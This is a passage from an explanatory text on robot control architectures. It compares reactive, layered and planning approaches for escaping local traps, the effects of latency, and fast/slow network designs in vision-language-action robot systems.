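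At the stopping point in front of the flat wall, the two gradients are exactly opposite, so nothing remains of the weaker one. The controller detects this conflict when both gradients are strong, nearly opposite and similar in size. It then explores at right angles to the stronger gradient, in the direction that best continues the robot's recent motion. It stops exploring when the gradients are no longer opposed or one clearly dominates. The thresholds for starting and stopping differ, so the robot doesn't start exploring again right after it stops.

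Mengers and Brock first tested this on 100 simulated navigation problems: 20 obstacle maps with five start-goal pairs each. They used the best balance between attraction and repulsion for each baseline.

| Controller | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 100% |
| Best fixed order of priority | 94% |
| Sum of all gradients | 77% |
| Strongest gradient only | 67% |
| Ordinary potential field | 55% |
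| Worst fixed order of priority | 49% |

The second test, pushT, requires a robot to push a T-shaped block into a target position. From the wrong side, every available push makes matters worse, so the robot has to go round the block first. With realistic noise, the full method solved all 100 starting arrangements. A version that followed only the strongest gradient solved none, and a *diffusion policy*, a neural network trained on demonstrations, solved 84%. Without noise, the full method fell to 98% or 93%, depending on how it set its thresholds, and the diffusion policy fell to 55%. The full method's failures were repeating cycles that any small disturbance would have broken, so noise helped it here.

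On a real robot arm with a camera, the controller completed 49 of 50 pushing trials. Mengers and Brock varied the block's shape and weight distribution and disturbed some runs by hand. Success dropped to 12% when the controller could resolve conflicts only between joint movements, and to 34% when it used a fixed order of priority.

Mengers and Brock conclude that control may be able to produce much of the behaviour usually attributed to planning. Their results support this for the tasks they tested, but they did not compare their controller with a planner. They argue that a planner for the pushing task would have to predict motion that depends on a weight distribution the camera can't see. That reason doesn't apply to the navigation problems, where a planner with a map would be an obvious comparison. Bug2 would also have been a stronger baseline there than an ordinary potential field, if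 the robot knew its own position and the goal's. Mengers and Brock do not claim that their method always succeeds, and 100 successes in 100 problems are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

### When local escape is enough

Local escape can't help a robot that no longer has a way out, like the one that dropped down the step inside the U. Mengers and Brock exclude similar problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and Rubik's cube, in which an early wrong move blocks progress much later. The robot must also be able to wait and explore safely, so local escape doesn't suit the car on the railway crossing unless the window is short and the exit is close.

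The remaining drawback is the extra distance, which grows with the size of the obstacle. A building 100 metres long and 50 metres wide has a perimeter of 300 metres, so getting around it can add up to 300 metres to the trip with Bug2 and up to 450 with Bug1. At half a metre per second, 450 metres takes 15 minutes. This may be acceptable for a robot that explores a collapsed building once, but not for one that delivers parcels.

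The robot also repeats this detour on every trip, because Lumelsky and Stepanov deliberately left learning out of Bug2. Over 50 deliveries past the U, it drives 18 metres each time, about 430 metres more in total than by the shortest route. If it kept a map of the wall from its first trip, it could plan the 9.4-metre route for the other 49.

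## Adding a deliberative layer and choosing what it hands down

A robot that has mapped the U-shaped wall can search the map for the short route before each trip. The search takes too long to repeat on every pass through the control loop, so the designer has to run it separately, decide what starts it, and put its result in a form the fast controller can follow.

### A controller, a sequencer and a deliberator

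Tooth and Rocky III, small robots that Gat worked on, fetched objects reliably, but giving them a new task meant rewriting their program. Around 1991, at least three groups working more or less independently solved this problem with the same three components, which Gat calls the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator. The components run as separate processes, so a slow one doesn't hold up a fast one.

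The *controller* contains a library of feedback loops for tasks such as following a wall or driving to a point without hitting anything. Each pass through a loop has to finish within a short, fixed time. The *sequencer* chooses which loop to run and sets its parameters, such as the point to drive to. It has to keep up with events, so it normally does no searching. The *deliberator* does the slow work, mainly planning. The robot may switch loops several times during a single search.

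Gat explains why there are three components by what each one stores. The controller stores nothing, or only values that expire after a fixed time. The sequencer stores a record of the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried. The deliberator stores predictions about the future. Anything stored can stop matching the world, so a controller that stores nothing avoids that problem. But it can't get out of the trap behind the flat wall, because the robot needs a memory of where it was to detect that it has stayed in one place, and a prediction to find a good way round without driving it first.

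The ring argument also supports a middle layer, because some component has to choose abruptly between left and right at a pillar and remember the choice. Gat keeps abrupt changes out of the controller and assigns them to the sequencer. In his robot Alfred, the controller turned away from an obstacle on one side, but when the obstacle was straight ahead it had no basis for choosing a direction, so the sequencer chose.

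Alfred was a wheeled robot 12 inches (30 cm) across, carrying a laptop that ran the two upper layers. At a contest in 1993, it was the only robot to complete an event that required working out its position in a maze, finding a coffeepot and delivering it. People had to tell it when a coffeepot was near, because its sensors couldn't detect one. One person wrote all the contest code in three days. The deliberator used simple exhaustive searches, and Gat credits the sequencer with making these enough. A single contest is weak evidence for that, since nobody entered the same robot without a sequencer.

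Gat bases the three layers on the kinds of algorithm that had worked on real robots, and claims no theoretical basis for them. He ignored the boundaries between layers where that was practical. For example, after a collision, the robot Alfred reversed for a few seconds to relieve the strain on its drive mechanism. Ideally this response belonged in the sequencer, but Gat put it in the controller because it had to happen immediately. He also notes that the controller could contain the planner if the world changed slowly enough or planning were fast enough.

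### Which layer starts the planner

In the 3T architecture, named for its three tiers, the planner directs the sequencer. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) gives the example of a repair robot on a space station. The planner turns the day's goals into a list of tasks: go to a camera site, attach to it, unload a repaired camera, and detach. For each task it picks a *reactive action package* (RAP), a stored procedure with different methods for different circumstances. The package for attaching to a hull uses a magnet if the hull is magnetic and a gripper otherwise.

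The sequencer then switches on the feedback loops the package needs, along with monitors that report events such as arrival. It stops or replaces the loops when an event occurs, a time limit runs out, or the planner changes the plan.

ATLANTIS, Gat's own architecture, reverses the relationship. The sequencer runs the task and queries the deliberator when it needs something such as a route. The two designs overlap in practice, because a 3T sequencer can also query a planning program during a task, and an ATLANTIS sequencer can request a complete plan and carry it out.

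In the Autonomous Robot Architecture (AuRA), planning stops once the robot starts to move. In *Planning to Behave*, Arkin and MacKenzie describe three levels of planning. A mission planner sets the overall aims, a navigator finds a route of straight segments on a map, and a pilot selects and adjusts the behaviours for one segment at a time. The behaviours then run without using the map. If they can't get the robot to its target, the planner starts again, first with the map the robot has built while driving and then, if that fails, with the original one.

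| Architecture | What starts the planner | What the planner hands down |
|---|---|---|
| 3T | New goals, or a problem that the planner detects while monitoring results | A list of tasks, each with a stored procedure |
| ATLANTIS | A query from the sequencer | An answer, such as a route |
| AuRA | A new mission, or a segment that the behaviours could not complete | A route, and a set of behaviours for each segment |

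AuRA depends on a good progress monitor because its planner does nothing during a segment until the behaviours fail. Waiting for failure is acceptable behind the flat wall, but at the drop inside the U the planner would step in too late.

The planner later used in 3T was designed to predict such failures. According to Elsaesser and Slack (1993), in *Integrating Delibrative Planning in a Robot Architecture*, the planner rechecks the preconditions of later steps whenever the observed situation changes, so it can detect a failure several steps ahead. This would help at the drop only if the planner's model included the drop. Elsaesser and Slack were still connecting the planner to the sequencer when they wrote the paper, and they report no trials.

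Elsaesser and Slack explain why a planner shouldn't command the feedback loops directly. A classical planner works out the state that follows each action, but an instruction such as "keep walking until you reach the door" produces an unknown number of states. The sequencer can store this instruction as a routine, which the planner then treats as a single step, and this also keeps the planner's search small. They reserve planning for problems that no stored routine covers, such as working out which tools to collect before a repair.

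Many tasks don't need such a planner. Bonasso and colleagues describe Chip, a robot that cleared rubbish from a floor with only the two lower layers of 3T and a separate module that kept track of the cleaned area. Over many trials it picked up hundreds of pieces and ran for several hours without difficulty.

### Waypoints past the wall

At its simplest, a planner hands down a list of *waypoints*, intermediate targets that the robot visits in order. In the potential-field example, the flat wall spans x = 4 to x = 5 and y = −3 to y = 3. The goal is at (0, 0), and the robot is stuck at (6, 0). A planner with a map of the wall returns the waypoints (7, 5) and (2, 5), and the sequencer gives them to the controller as targets, one at a time.

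| Leg | Length (m) | Distance to the current target (m) | Distance to the goal (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) to (7, 5) | 5.1 | Falls from 5.1 to 0 | Rises from 6 to 8.6 |
| (7, 5) to (2, 5) | 5.0 | Falls from 5.0 to 0 | Falls from 8.6 to 5.4 |
| (2, 5) to (0, 0) | 5.4 | Falls from 5.4 to 0 | Falls from 5.4 to 0 |

The route is about 15.5 metres long. A robot that tries to get closer to the goal at every step would never take the first leg. With waypoints, the controller can keep its old rule, because each leg brings the robot steadily closer to its current target.

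The progress monitor has to use the current target too. If it still measured distance to the goal, the robot would drive 8.8 metres before it was as close to the goal as when it started, and the monitor might report a trap before then.

The waypoints remove the trap by changing the direction of the attraction. The wall's eastern face pushes the robot due east, so the robot can stop in front of it only where the target pulls due west. The goal pulls due west at y = 0, but a waypoint does so only at y = 5, which is past the end of the face at y = 3.

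Either waypoint alone would free this robot. The point (7, 5) is outside the trap's basin, and a robot attracted to (2, 5) slides north along the wall's face and around the corner. The planner supplies both so that the straight lines between successive targets don't cross the wall.

### Where to put a waypoint

Waypoints should lie outside the range of the obstacles' repulsion, which is 2 metres in this example. Both (7, 5) and (2, 5) are 2.8 metres from the nearest corner, and the leg between them passes exactly 2 metres north of the wall.

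A waypoint at (6, 4) would be only 1.4 metres from the corner. At the waypoint the attraction is zero but the wall still repels the robot, so the robot would come to rest about 30 centimetres beyond it. If the sequencer switches targets only when the robot is within 20 centimetres of the waypoint, it would never switch, and the planner would have created a new trap. Staying clear of the repulsion makes the route longer, though. The shortest possible route, which touches both corners of the wall, is 9.2 metres.

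A robot can stop short of even a well-placed waypoint if an unmapped obstacle is nearby. The attraction fades as the robot approaches its target, so a weak repulsion is enough to stop it. Choi (1993), in *Contingency-Tolerant Robot Motion Planning and Control*, solves this by switching to the next target before the robot reaches the current one. The robot can't skip the final goal, so near the goal the controller reduces the range of the repulsion instead.

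### A cost for every position

A list of waypoints helps only while the robot stays near the planned route. Suppose somebody carries the robot back to (7, 0) after it has started the last leg. Its target is still the goal, so it drives back into the trap.

To avoid this, a planner can hand down a *cost-to-go*, a number for every position on the map that gives the length of the shortest clear route from there to the goal. A simple program can calculate an approximation as follows:

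1. Divide the map into cells and give the goal's cell the value 0.
2. Give each free cell next to it the value 1.
3. Give each free, unlabelled cell next to those the value 2, and continue outward until every reachable cell has a value.

Every labelled cell except the goal's then has a neighbour with a lower value, so a robot that always moves to a lower value can't get stuck. For the flat wall, the exact length of the shortest path to the goal is 9.2 metres from (6, 0) and 8.2 metres from (6, 1). Moving north shortens the remaining path even though it increases the straight-line distance. Moving south shortens it equally, so the robot has to pick a side and remember its choice.

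The global dynamic window approach, which Brock and Khatib published in 1999, uses such a cost to steer a fast robot. At every control step, the controller considers only velocities that the motors can reach almost immediately and that leave room to stop before a collision. It scores them by both speed and how well they follow the direction in which the cost falls, then carries out the best one. The original dynamic window approach scored direction by how closely the robot headed straight for the goal, so walls could trap the robot.

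The cost-to-go covers only obstacles on the map, so a robot that meets a new wall can get stuck there until the program adds the wall and recalculates. If the designer simply adds the old repulsion to the new cost, two posts beside a narrow doorway could also push the robot back, as in the earlier example, even though the planned route runs through the doorway.

### A choice of behaviour, or advice

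The upper layers can also keep the target and change the rule the controller follows. Behind the flat wall, the sequencer could switch from the potential field to wall-following, then switch back once the robot has passed the end of the wall. The point (6, 0) is an equilibrium only of the potential field, so the robot leaves it as soon as wall-following starts. The planner has to supply only a direction, left or right, and a condition for switching back, which suits a robot with a poor estimate of its position. But wall-following can cause a robot to circle an obstacle forever, so the condition for switching back needs the same care as in Bug2.

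Another option is to hand down what Gat calls *advice*, an extra input that the lower layer uses along with its sensor readings. Tooth and Rocky III worked this way, unlike Brooks's subsumption robots. Alfred's controller followed a commanded heading only when there was no clear reason to turn away from an obstacle, and it stopped for anything close in front regardless of the heading. This let the robot avoid obstacles even when its instructions were wrong.

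Advice may be too weak to remove a trap. Suppose the planner advises the robot at (6, 0) to go north, and the controller adds a constant northward pull of 1 to the forces in the potential field. The goal pulls the robot back towards the axis with a force equal to the robot's distance from the axis, so the robot moves 1 metre north and stops at (6, 1). Only a northward pull greater than 3 takes it past the end of the wall. If the northward pull replaces the goal's attraction instead of adding to it, any strength is enough. The designer must decide which instructions the controller may reject, and what happens when it does.

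### Calling a slower method when a faster one fails

After having trouble with rules of thumb, Koren and Borenstein had CARMEL call a global planner whenever it detected a trap. They published no runs comparing the two methods.

Choi tested a more gradual version, in which the robot tries two faster methods before making a completely new plan. It was meant for offices, where the walls and large furniture are on the map but chairs and waste bins are not. A single planned path is too strict there, because one chair can block it even when there is room to pass. Choi also criticises the scheme of waypoints and potential fields that Krogh and Thorpe proposed in 1986, because a chair may stand on a waypoint or hide it.

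Choi's planner therefore hands down a *channel*, a chain of adjoining rectangular areas that contain no known obstacles. (If the robot's orientation matters, the rectangles become three-dimensional boxes.) The robot can take any path inside the channel, and responds to obstacles in three stages:

1. **Follow a potential field.** A target further along the channel attracts the robot, while the sides of the channel and any obstacles it senses repel it. If there are no unexpected obstacles, the field has no traps.
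2. **Replan locally.** If the robot's direction of motion changes abruptly, for example by more than 90 degrees, the program starts to watch for a trap. If the robot is still close to the same place after a set time, the program searches the current rectangle for a path to the next one. It adds a valley-shaped potential along this path, which guides the robot without fixing its exact route.
3. **Replan globally.** If the local search fails, the program extends it to earlier rectangles. If the channel is blocked or the larger search would take too long, the program adds the sensed obstacles to the map and plans a new channel.

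This order suits offices because most unexpected obstacles in them are small and scattered. It works less well when a large object blocks a whole corridor. The robot senses only part of the object at first, so it may escape from one trap into another several times before the local search fails. Choi suggests that skipping local replanning may be faster where such blockages are common.

In one simulated workspace, the robot reached its goal even when its range readings were off by as much as 30% of the sensors' maximum range. It failed at 40%, when false readings made a clear passage look blocked. Errors in the sensors' direction mattered less, at least with scattered obstacles. A real robot, GOFER, drove among unexpected obstacles and escaped a trap formed by three of them, using infrared sensors that reached about 46 centimetres. Choi describes these results as satisfactory but gives no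 success rate. GOFER estimated its position from the rotation of its wheels, so the system became unreliable if the wheels slipped.

Choi also states that the robot will always find a route if one exists, but only if nothing else moves and sensing is perfect. The local and global searches both use stored sensor readings, so the robot may still treat a route as blocked by a person who has since walked away.

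### Planning and reacting on the same robot arm

Kappler, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Perception meets Reactive Motion Generation*, compared a planner, a reactive controller and a combination of the two on the same robot. It had a fixed base, two seven-jointed arms and a depth camera. Across 333 experiments, all three systems used the same basic software for perception and motion:

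- The sense-plan-act system took one depth image at the start and received no further visual feedback. It had up to 2 seconds to plan.
- The reactive system updated its information about objects and obstacles continuously, but considered only what was near the arm.
- The combined system used the same reactive controller and also replanned the next three seconds of movement 5 to 10 times a second.

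The combined system's planner handed down a feedback rule that also covered positions near the planned path, so it was still useful if the arm moved off the path between updates. The controller combined this rule with others that pushed the arm away from obstacles. For a single direction of motion, the method amounts to a weighted average of the accelerations that the rules request:

a = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

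The weight of an obstacle rule rises as the arm approaches the obstacle. Suppose the planner's rule outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² towards the target with a weight of 1, and an obstacle rule outputs 4 m/s² in the opposite direction with a weight of 9. Their weighted average is (2 − 36)/10 = −3.4 m/s², so the arm accelerates away from the obstacle.

In the main test, the robot had to pick up a container and place it on the other side of a box. Moving the box closer to the robot's base made the task harder. The table gives the number of successful runs.

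| Position of the box | Reactive | Sense-plan-act | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 cm (easiest) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0 cm | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 cm | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 10 cm | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 15 cm (hardest) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| All fixed positions | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Box put in the way during the run | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

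The reactive system's score in the last row is misleading. Kappler and colleagues report that the arm picked up the container but got stuck at a local minimum, and that it reached the goal only after somebody removed the box. Its three successes apparently relied on this help. The sense-plan-act arm hit the box, while the combined system found a way round it.

With the box fixed, the combined system did better than the reactive one, but the numbers are small. If the two were equally good, a gap of at least five successes in either direction would occur about 8% of the time, after allowing for the box's position. The difference between the combined system and sense-plan-act is even smaller.

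The advantage of continuous feedback is much clearer in another task, where the robot had to touch the tip of a drill with its fingertip while people moved a box or the drill. The reactive and combined systems succeeded in all nine of these runs, and the sense-plan-act system failed in all nine. Feedback also saved time in the easiest fixed-box tests. The reactive and combined systems took about 13 to 14 seconds, while the sense-plan-act system took 21 because it had to stop and plan before each movement.

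Sense-plan-act was an easy baseline to beat when things moved, because it took only one image. Kappler and colleagues mention a stronger version that senses again at chosen moments during the task, but they did not test it. Their results therefore support continuous feedback over sensing only once, but provide less evidence about how often a planner needs new information.

The combined system still failed in half of its runs with the box in the hardest position. Its planner improves a path through small changes, so it can settle on a local optimum. It also plans only three seconds ahead, and a planner with too short a horizon can leave a robot in a trap. Suppose a planner for the robot at (6, 0) considers only the next 3 metres of driving and picks the path that ends at the shortest straight-line distance from the goal. It sends the robot to the wall's face at (5, 0). To get closer, the robot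 would have to drive more than 4 metres, along the face and around the end of the wall, so every new plan keeps it where it is.

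## Setting the speed of each layer

A designer has to choose an update rate for every layer. Kappler and colleagues had their robot arm's planner update its path 5 to 10 times a second and did not test other rates. A fast layer has little time to compute, and a slow one acts on old information. *Latency* is the time between a change in the world and the action that takes account of it. It includes waiting for the next measurement, sensing, computing and starting to move.

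### How delay makes a robot swerve

Koren and Borenstein derived a formula for when delay makes a robot steered by a potential field oscillate. Suppose a robot drives down the middle of a long corridor. Both walls repel it, and the two forces cancel. If the robot drifts left, the left wall pushes it back, but the correction comes late. The robot is still turning right after it has crossed the middle, so it has to correct again in the other direction. If the delay is too long for the width of the corridor, the swings grow. They die out only if

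L^(n+1) > 2nWⁿV(T + τ)f

Here W is the robot's width, V is its speed and T is the time between control updates. The time constant τ describes how slowly the steering motor responds. The repulsion weakens with the nth power of the distance, and f is the strength of the repulsion relative to the attraction.

Koren and Borenstein describe L only as an "environment parameter". The formula makes sense if L is the distance from the robot's centre to each wall, which is half the corridor's width. Their condition for a robot beside a single wall has a factor of n, while the corridor condition has 2n. Between two walls, moving sideways strengthens one repulsion and weakens the other, so the net force changes twice as fast.

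For the robot CARMEL, n = 2, W = 0.8 metres, V = 0.8 metres per second, τ = 0.3 seconds and f = 0.8.

| Time between updates T (s) | Smallest L (m) | Narrowest stable corridor (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 0.065 (CARMEL) | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 2.19 |

Even a computer that updated instantly would have let CARMEL use corridors only 11 centimetres narrower, because the steering motor accounts for 0.3 of the 0.365 seconds of delay. Driving more slowly would have helped more. Speed and delay appear in the formula only as the product V(T + τ), which is roughly the distance the robot covers before a correction takes effect. With updates every half second, the robot could still use the 1.69-metre corridor at about 0.37 metres per second.

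In Koren and Borenstein's experiment, one wall of the corridor jutted out partway along. CARMEL adjusted its path smoothly in a wide corridor, but in a narrow one it began to oscillate and eventually hit the wall. They show one run in each corridor. These runs support the general prediction but can't confirm the exact limit.

The formula covers only small deviations from the middle of the corridor, and it uses an approximation for the delay that holds only when T is very short (e^(−sT) ≈ 1 − sT). Without the approximation, the limit also depends on the steering gain, which is how strongly the robot steers in response to an error. At T = 0.5 seconds, the smallest L is 1.06 metres for a gain of 1 per second and 0.97 metres for a gain of 5, so the approximate figure of 1.09 is slightly larger than necessary. Koren and Borenstein mention robots that updated only every 3 seconds, and the approximation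 is much worse for those.

### Where the time goes

A designer should time every part of a loop before speeding up any of them. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports these measurements for a robot controlled by a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

| Source of delay | Average (ms) |
|---|---|
| Camera takes the image and timestamps it | 17.7 |
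| Image reaches the computer | 32.8 |
| Model computes the actions | 61.6 |
| Robot starts to move after the command | 15.3 |
| Total | 127.4 |

The model accounts for just under half of the total latency, so a model twice as fast would cut it by only about a quarter. The robot's joint readings took 26.4 milliseconds to arrive, about half as long as the images. Unless the software corrects for the difference, the model combines an older picture of the scene with a newer record of the arm's position.

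Small delays matter more when the model runs on a remote server. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that needs a new decision every 100 milliseconds. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds. Moving images between programs takes another 6 to 18 milliseconds with ROS, a widely used robot software framework, or 1.5 to 3 with the camera maker's software. That leaves between 2 and about 28 milliseconds for the network round trip.

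### Why two unlike layers can beat one

CARMEL used one loop for everything. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2021) explains when two loops with different speeds do better. Its example is a mountain biker, who sees a bend in the trail well ahead but usually doesn't feel a bump until the bike hits it.

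They model the biker's sideways distance from the middle of the trail as

x(t + 1) = x(t) + w(t) + u(t),

where w is the disturbance from bumps and bends, and u is the correction. Suppose that no disturbance is larger than 1 unit per step. If the correction comes T steps late, up to T units of error can build up first.

Limited precision adds a second error. A controller that can send only R bits per step has 2ᴿ corrections to choose from, so it can't cancel the error exactly. Let b be the largest error left after a correction. The next disturbance can raise it to b + 1, and the best choice of correction divides this by 2ᴿ. So b = (b + 1)/2ᴿ, which gives b = 1/(2ᴿ − 1). Nakahira and colleagues prove that even the best controller has a worst-case error of at least

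max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1).

T is the delay minus any advance warning, so a biker who sees the bend early enough has no delay error at all.

The body has to trade a nerve's speed against the amount of information it carries. A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few thick fibres, which are fast, or many thin ones, which carry more information. Nakahira and colleagues write this as R = λT_s, where R is the rate at which the nerve carries information, T_s is the signalling delay and λ reflects the size of the nerve. The nerve from the balance organ has about 20,000 fibres and drives an eye reflex that takes about 10 milliseconds. The optic nerve has about a million much thinner fibres, and visual feedback takes about 100 milliseconds. Because of this difference, a hand shaken in front of the face blurs at one or two shakes a second, while a still hand blurs only when the head shakes more than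 about 20 times a second.

With two loops, the reflex loop handles bumps and the planning loop handles bends. Each leaves some error, and in the worst case both errors push the bike the same way, so they add. If bumps are at most ε times as large as the disturbances from bends, the total is at least

ε[T_r + T_i + 1/(2^(R_r) − 1)] + 1/(2^(R_p) − 1).

T_r and R_r are the reflex loop's signalling delay and rate, T_i is its other internal delay, and R_p is the planning loop's rate. The formula omits the planning loop's delay because it assumes the warning is longer than that delay.

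In one of their comparisons, Nakahira and colleagues set λ = 0.1, ε = 1 and T_i = 0, with 100 steps of warning. These settings give the following errors:

| Design | Reflex delay | Planning delay | Reflex error | Planning error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 100 | 100 | 100.0 | 0.001 | 100.0 |
| Best design with equal delays | 5 | 5 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Fast reflex, slow planning | 4 | 100 | 7.1 | 0.001 | 7.1 |

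All three designs use nerves of the same size. The design with two different loops performs best because delay harms the reflex loop's performance but not the planning loop's. This advantage depends on how much warning the planning loop gets. With only 10 steps, its delay can't exceed 10 steps, and the best total rises to 8.1.

Nakahira and colleagues had four people follow a winding trail on a screen with a gaming wheel to test whether the errors add. In some trials a motor jerked the wheel for half a second at a time to imitate bumps, in others the trail changed direction, and in others both happened. The error with both disturbances had a correlation of 0.57 with the sum of the two separate errors, and a test found no significant difference between them. This is modest support, because the sum accounts for only about a third of the variation and a test with four people can easily miss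 a real difference.

A second experiment varied the delay and precision of the steering. The delay ranged from −0.8 seconds, which gave people extra warning, to 0.4 seconds, and the precision ranged from 1 to 7 bits. When the software limited both, the increase over people's usual error was roughly the sum of the increases from each limit alone.

The participants sat still, and bumps did not affect their view. On a real trail, bumps shake the rider's head and make the bends harder to see, so the errors may not simply add. The same could happen to a walking robot with a camera on its head.

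The formula also describes the best possible controller, whereas CARMEL steered by a fixed rule that did not account for its own delay. A controller can offset some of its delay by predicting how its recent commands will move the body. *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* suggests that animals do this with internal copies of their motor commands. It cites a delay of about 160 milliseconds between human vision and arm movement. Top table-tennis players complete some strokes in under 200 milliseconds, which leaves little time to correct them by eye.

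### Robots with a slow and a fast network

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) suggests that robots would be more flexible with layered control like the brain's. Several companies already pair a slow network with a fast one, mainly because large models are too slow to control motors directly.

Figure's *Helix*, a system for humanoid robots, uses a *vision-language model* (VLM), a network that interprets images and text. The VLM has 7 billion parameters and runs 7 to 9 times a second. It condenses the scene and the instruction into a single list of numbers, called a latent vector, and puts it in shared memory. A motor network with 80 million parameters combines the latest vector with newer camera images and outputs commands for the upper body 200 times a second.

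The motor network therefore always works with a slightly old goal. If the VLM takes 125 milliseconds per pass, its vector is that old on arrival and 250 milliseconds old when the next one replaces it. Figure's engineers trained the motor network with a matching time offset, so it learned from similarly old vectors.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, added to keep the robot balanced and drive its joints 1,000 times a second. The 200 Hz network now sets targets for the whole body. Figure reports a four-minute run in which a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher, but neither announcement gives success rates or compares performance with and without the slow network.

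NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) passes the VLM's output, together with the robot's state, to an action network. The whole model takes 63.9 milliseconds to produce 16 actions on an L40 graphics card. NVIDIA describes this as a dual system, but *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does not count it as one because the action network receives no camera images of its own. The network can respond to a change in the scene only after the VLM has processed a new image.

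Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) runs its large network in the cloud, where it responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a smaller decoder on the robot. The robot receives 50 commands a second, but new camera information takes about 250 milliseconds to affect them. Commands can arrive faster than the system reacts because each pass through the model produces an *action chunk*, a short sequence of commands for the robot to carry out. The high command rate makes the motion smooth but doesn't shorten the reaction time. In 250 milliseconds, an object moving at 1 metre per second travels 25 centimetres. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* page describes a newer system in which a reasoning model plans and a vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the robot, but it doesn't give their update rates.

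In the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes a chunk and then waits for the next. If a chunk has S actions at intervals of Δt, and the model's round trip takes L_rt, the average rate is

S / (L_rt + SΔt).

*vla.cpp* (2026) tested this with an arm that carried out 25 actions at 20 Hz before each pause. As the round trip grew from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds, the measured rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions a second, close to the formula's 18.4 and 5.1. Even with the fastest model, the arm moved for 1.25 seconds at a time without using a new image.

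The robot can avoid the pause by continuing its old sequence of actions while the model computes a new one. The designer then has to decide when new observations should replace the old sequence, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. According to *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the fast part still waits for the slow one in several systems described as dual. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) proposes sending partial results to the fast part before the slow part finishes.

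Avoiding the pause helps on some tasks but not others. *VLALagBench* (2026) tested several VLAs on moving targets, including GR00T N1.7 with a latency of 200 milliseconds. On a task with a hinged or sliding object moving at 0.05 metres per second, lazy execution, an alternative to waiting, raised the success rate from 8.5% to 34.0%. On a task that involved releasing an object, it made almost no difference (30.0% and 32.0%). On grasping, waiting was better at six of the eight speeds tested. A designer should therefore try both methods on the actual task.

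*ZimaBlue* (2026) compared a slow network alone with the same network plus a fast branch that used the latest image. The fast branch reduced latency from 449.6 to 145.6 milliseconds and helped most on tasks that needed frequent visual correction.

Slow networks typically run at 1 to 5 Hz and fast ones at 20 to 50 Hz, according to *UniFS* (2026). If the gap is too large, the fast part works from outdated context, and if it is too small, the split saves little computation. The saving also depends on the hardware. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) found that limiting the vision-language model (VLM) to 5 Hz made action prediction 1.46 times as fast on Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, and limiting it to 10 Hz made it 1.30 times as fast. The gains were modest because the VLM could run at only 19 Hz on that computer even without a limit.

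### Does the slow network correct mistakes?

Cui and colleagues found that running the slow network less often hardly changed a robot's success, even when the objects were moving. They used CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm tries to complete five instructions in a row, and ran the slow network at intervals ranging from every step of the fast network to once in 60 steps, or once per task. If the slow network corrects the fast one's mistakes, running it less often should have made the robot worse.

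Cui and colleagues then looked for the words closest in meaning to the slow network's vector. Most of these words named the target object and the action in the instruction. The vector was always closer to "right" than to "left", even while a block moved left. They concluded that the slow network was mainly passing on the instruction.

They also trained it to predict the arm's movement so that it would use the image more. The table shows the average number of instructions completed out of five, over 1,000 sequences.

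| System | Standard instructions | More elaborate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Fast network alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With slow network | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| With extra training, updated every 10 steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| With extra training, updated once per task | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The slow network helped most when the wording was unfamiliar, as expected if it mainly interpreted language. After the extra training, updating it once per task was still almost as good as updating it every 10 steps. Removing the image from the slow network reduced the average from 3.45 to 1.77 in a smaller test of 100 sequences, but a single image at the start was apparently enough.

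*Latent Bridge* (2026) also found that frequent new images mattered much more than frequent use of the large model. A small network predicted how the large model's internal features would change, so the large model had to run only every fourth step. This lowered the success rate by less than 1 percentage point on average. Removing new images from the small network's input lowered it by 11 points on one set of tasks and 28 on a set of longer ones.

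These tests leave open whether a slow network can correct mistakes. In CALVIN, each instruction stays valid until the task is over, so the slow network rarely has a reason to change its output. Robots do make mistakes that a slow network could correct. *Body and Soul* (2026) found that VLAs chose the wrong object in 24% of failures and lost track of the order or progress of the task in another 19%. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding the bowl.

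To correct such a mistake, a robot must check whether its last action worked and be able to change what it does next. *RoboDuo* (2026) argues that a vector or text instruction alone can't end an action, test its result or try it again. In its design, a language model writes a short program at the start of each task. The program selects each step for a fast network to perform, checks the result after each attempt, and can repeat a failed step.

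Other designs let the slow part replace the plan. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026), a high-level planner made a new plan when the old one failed, which raised the success rate on another CALVIN test from 83.3% to 89.8%. After three more rounds of training, replanning added only about 3 points because the first plans were better. In *VLCP* (2026), a model rewrote the robot's control code during the task. It recovered from only 27.3% of failures, though a robot that never looked again would have recovered from none.

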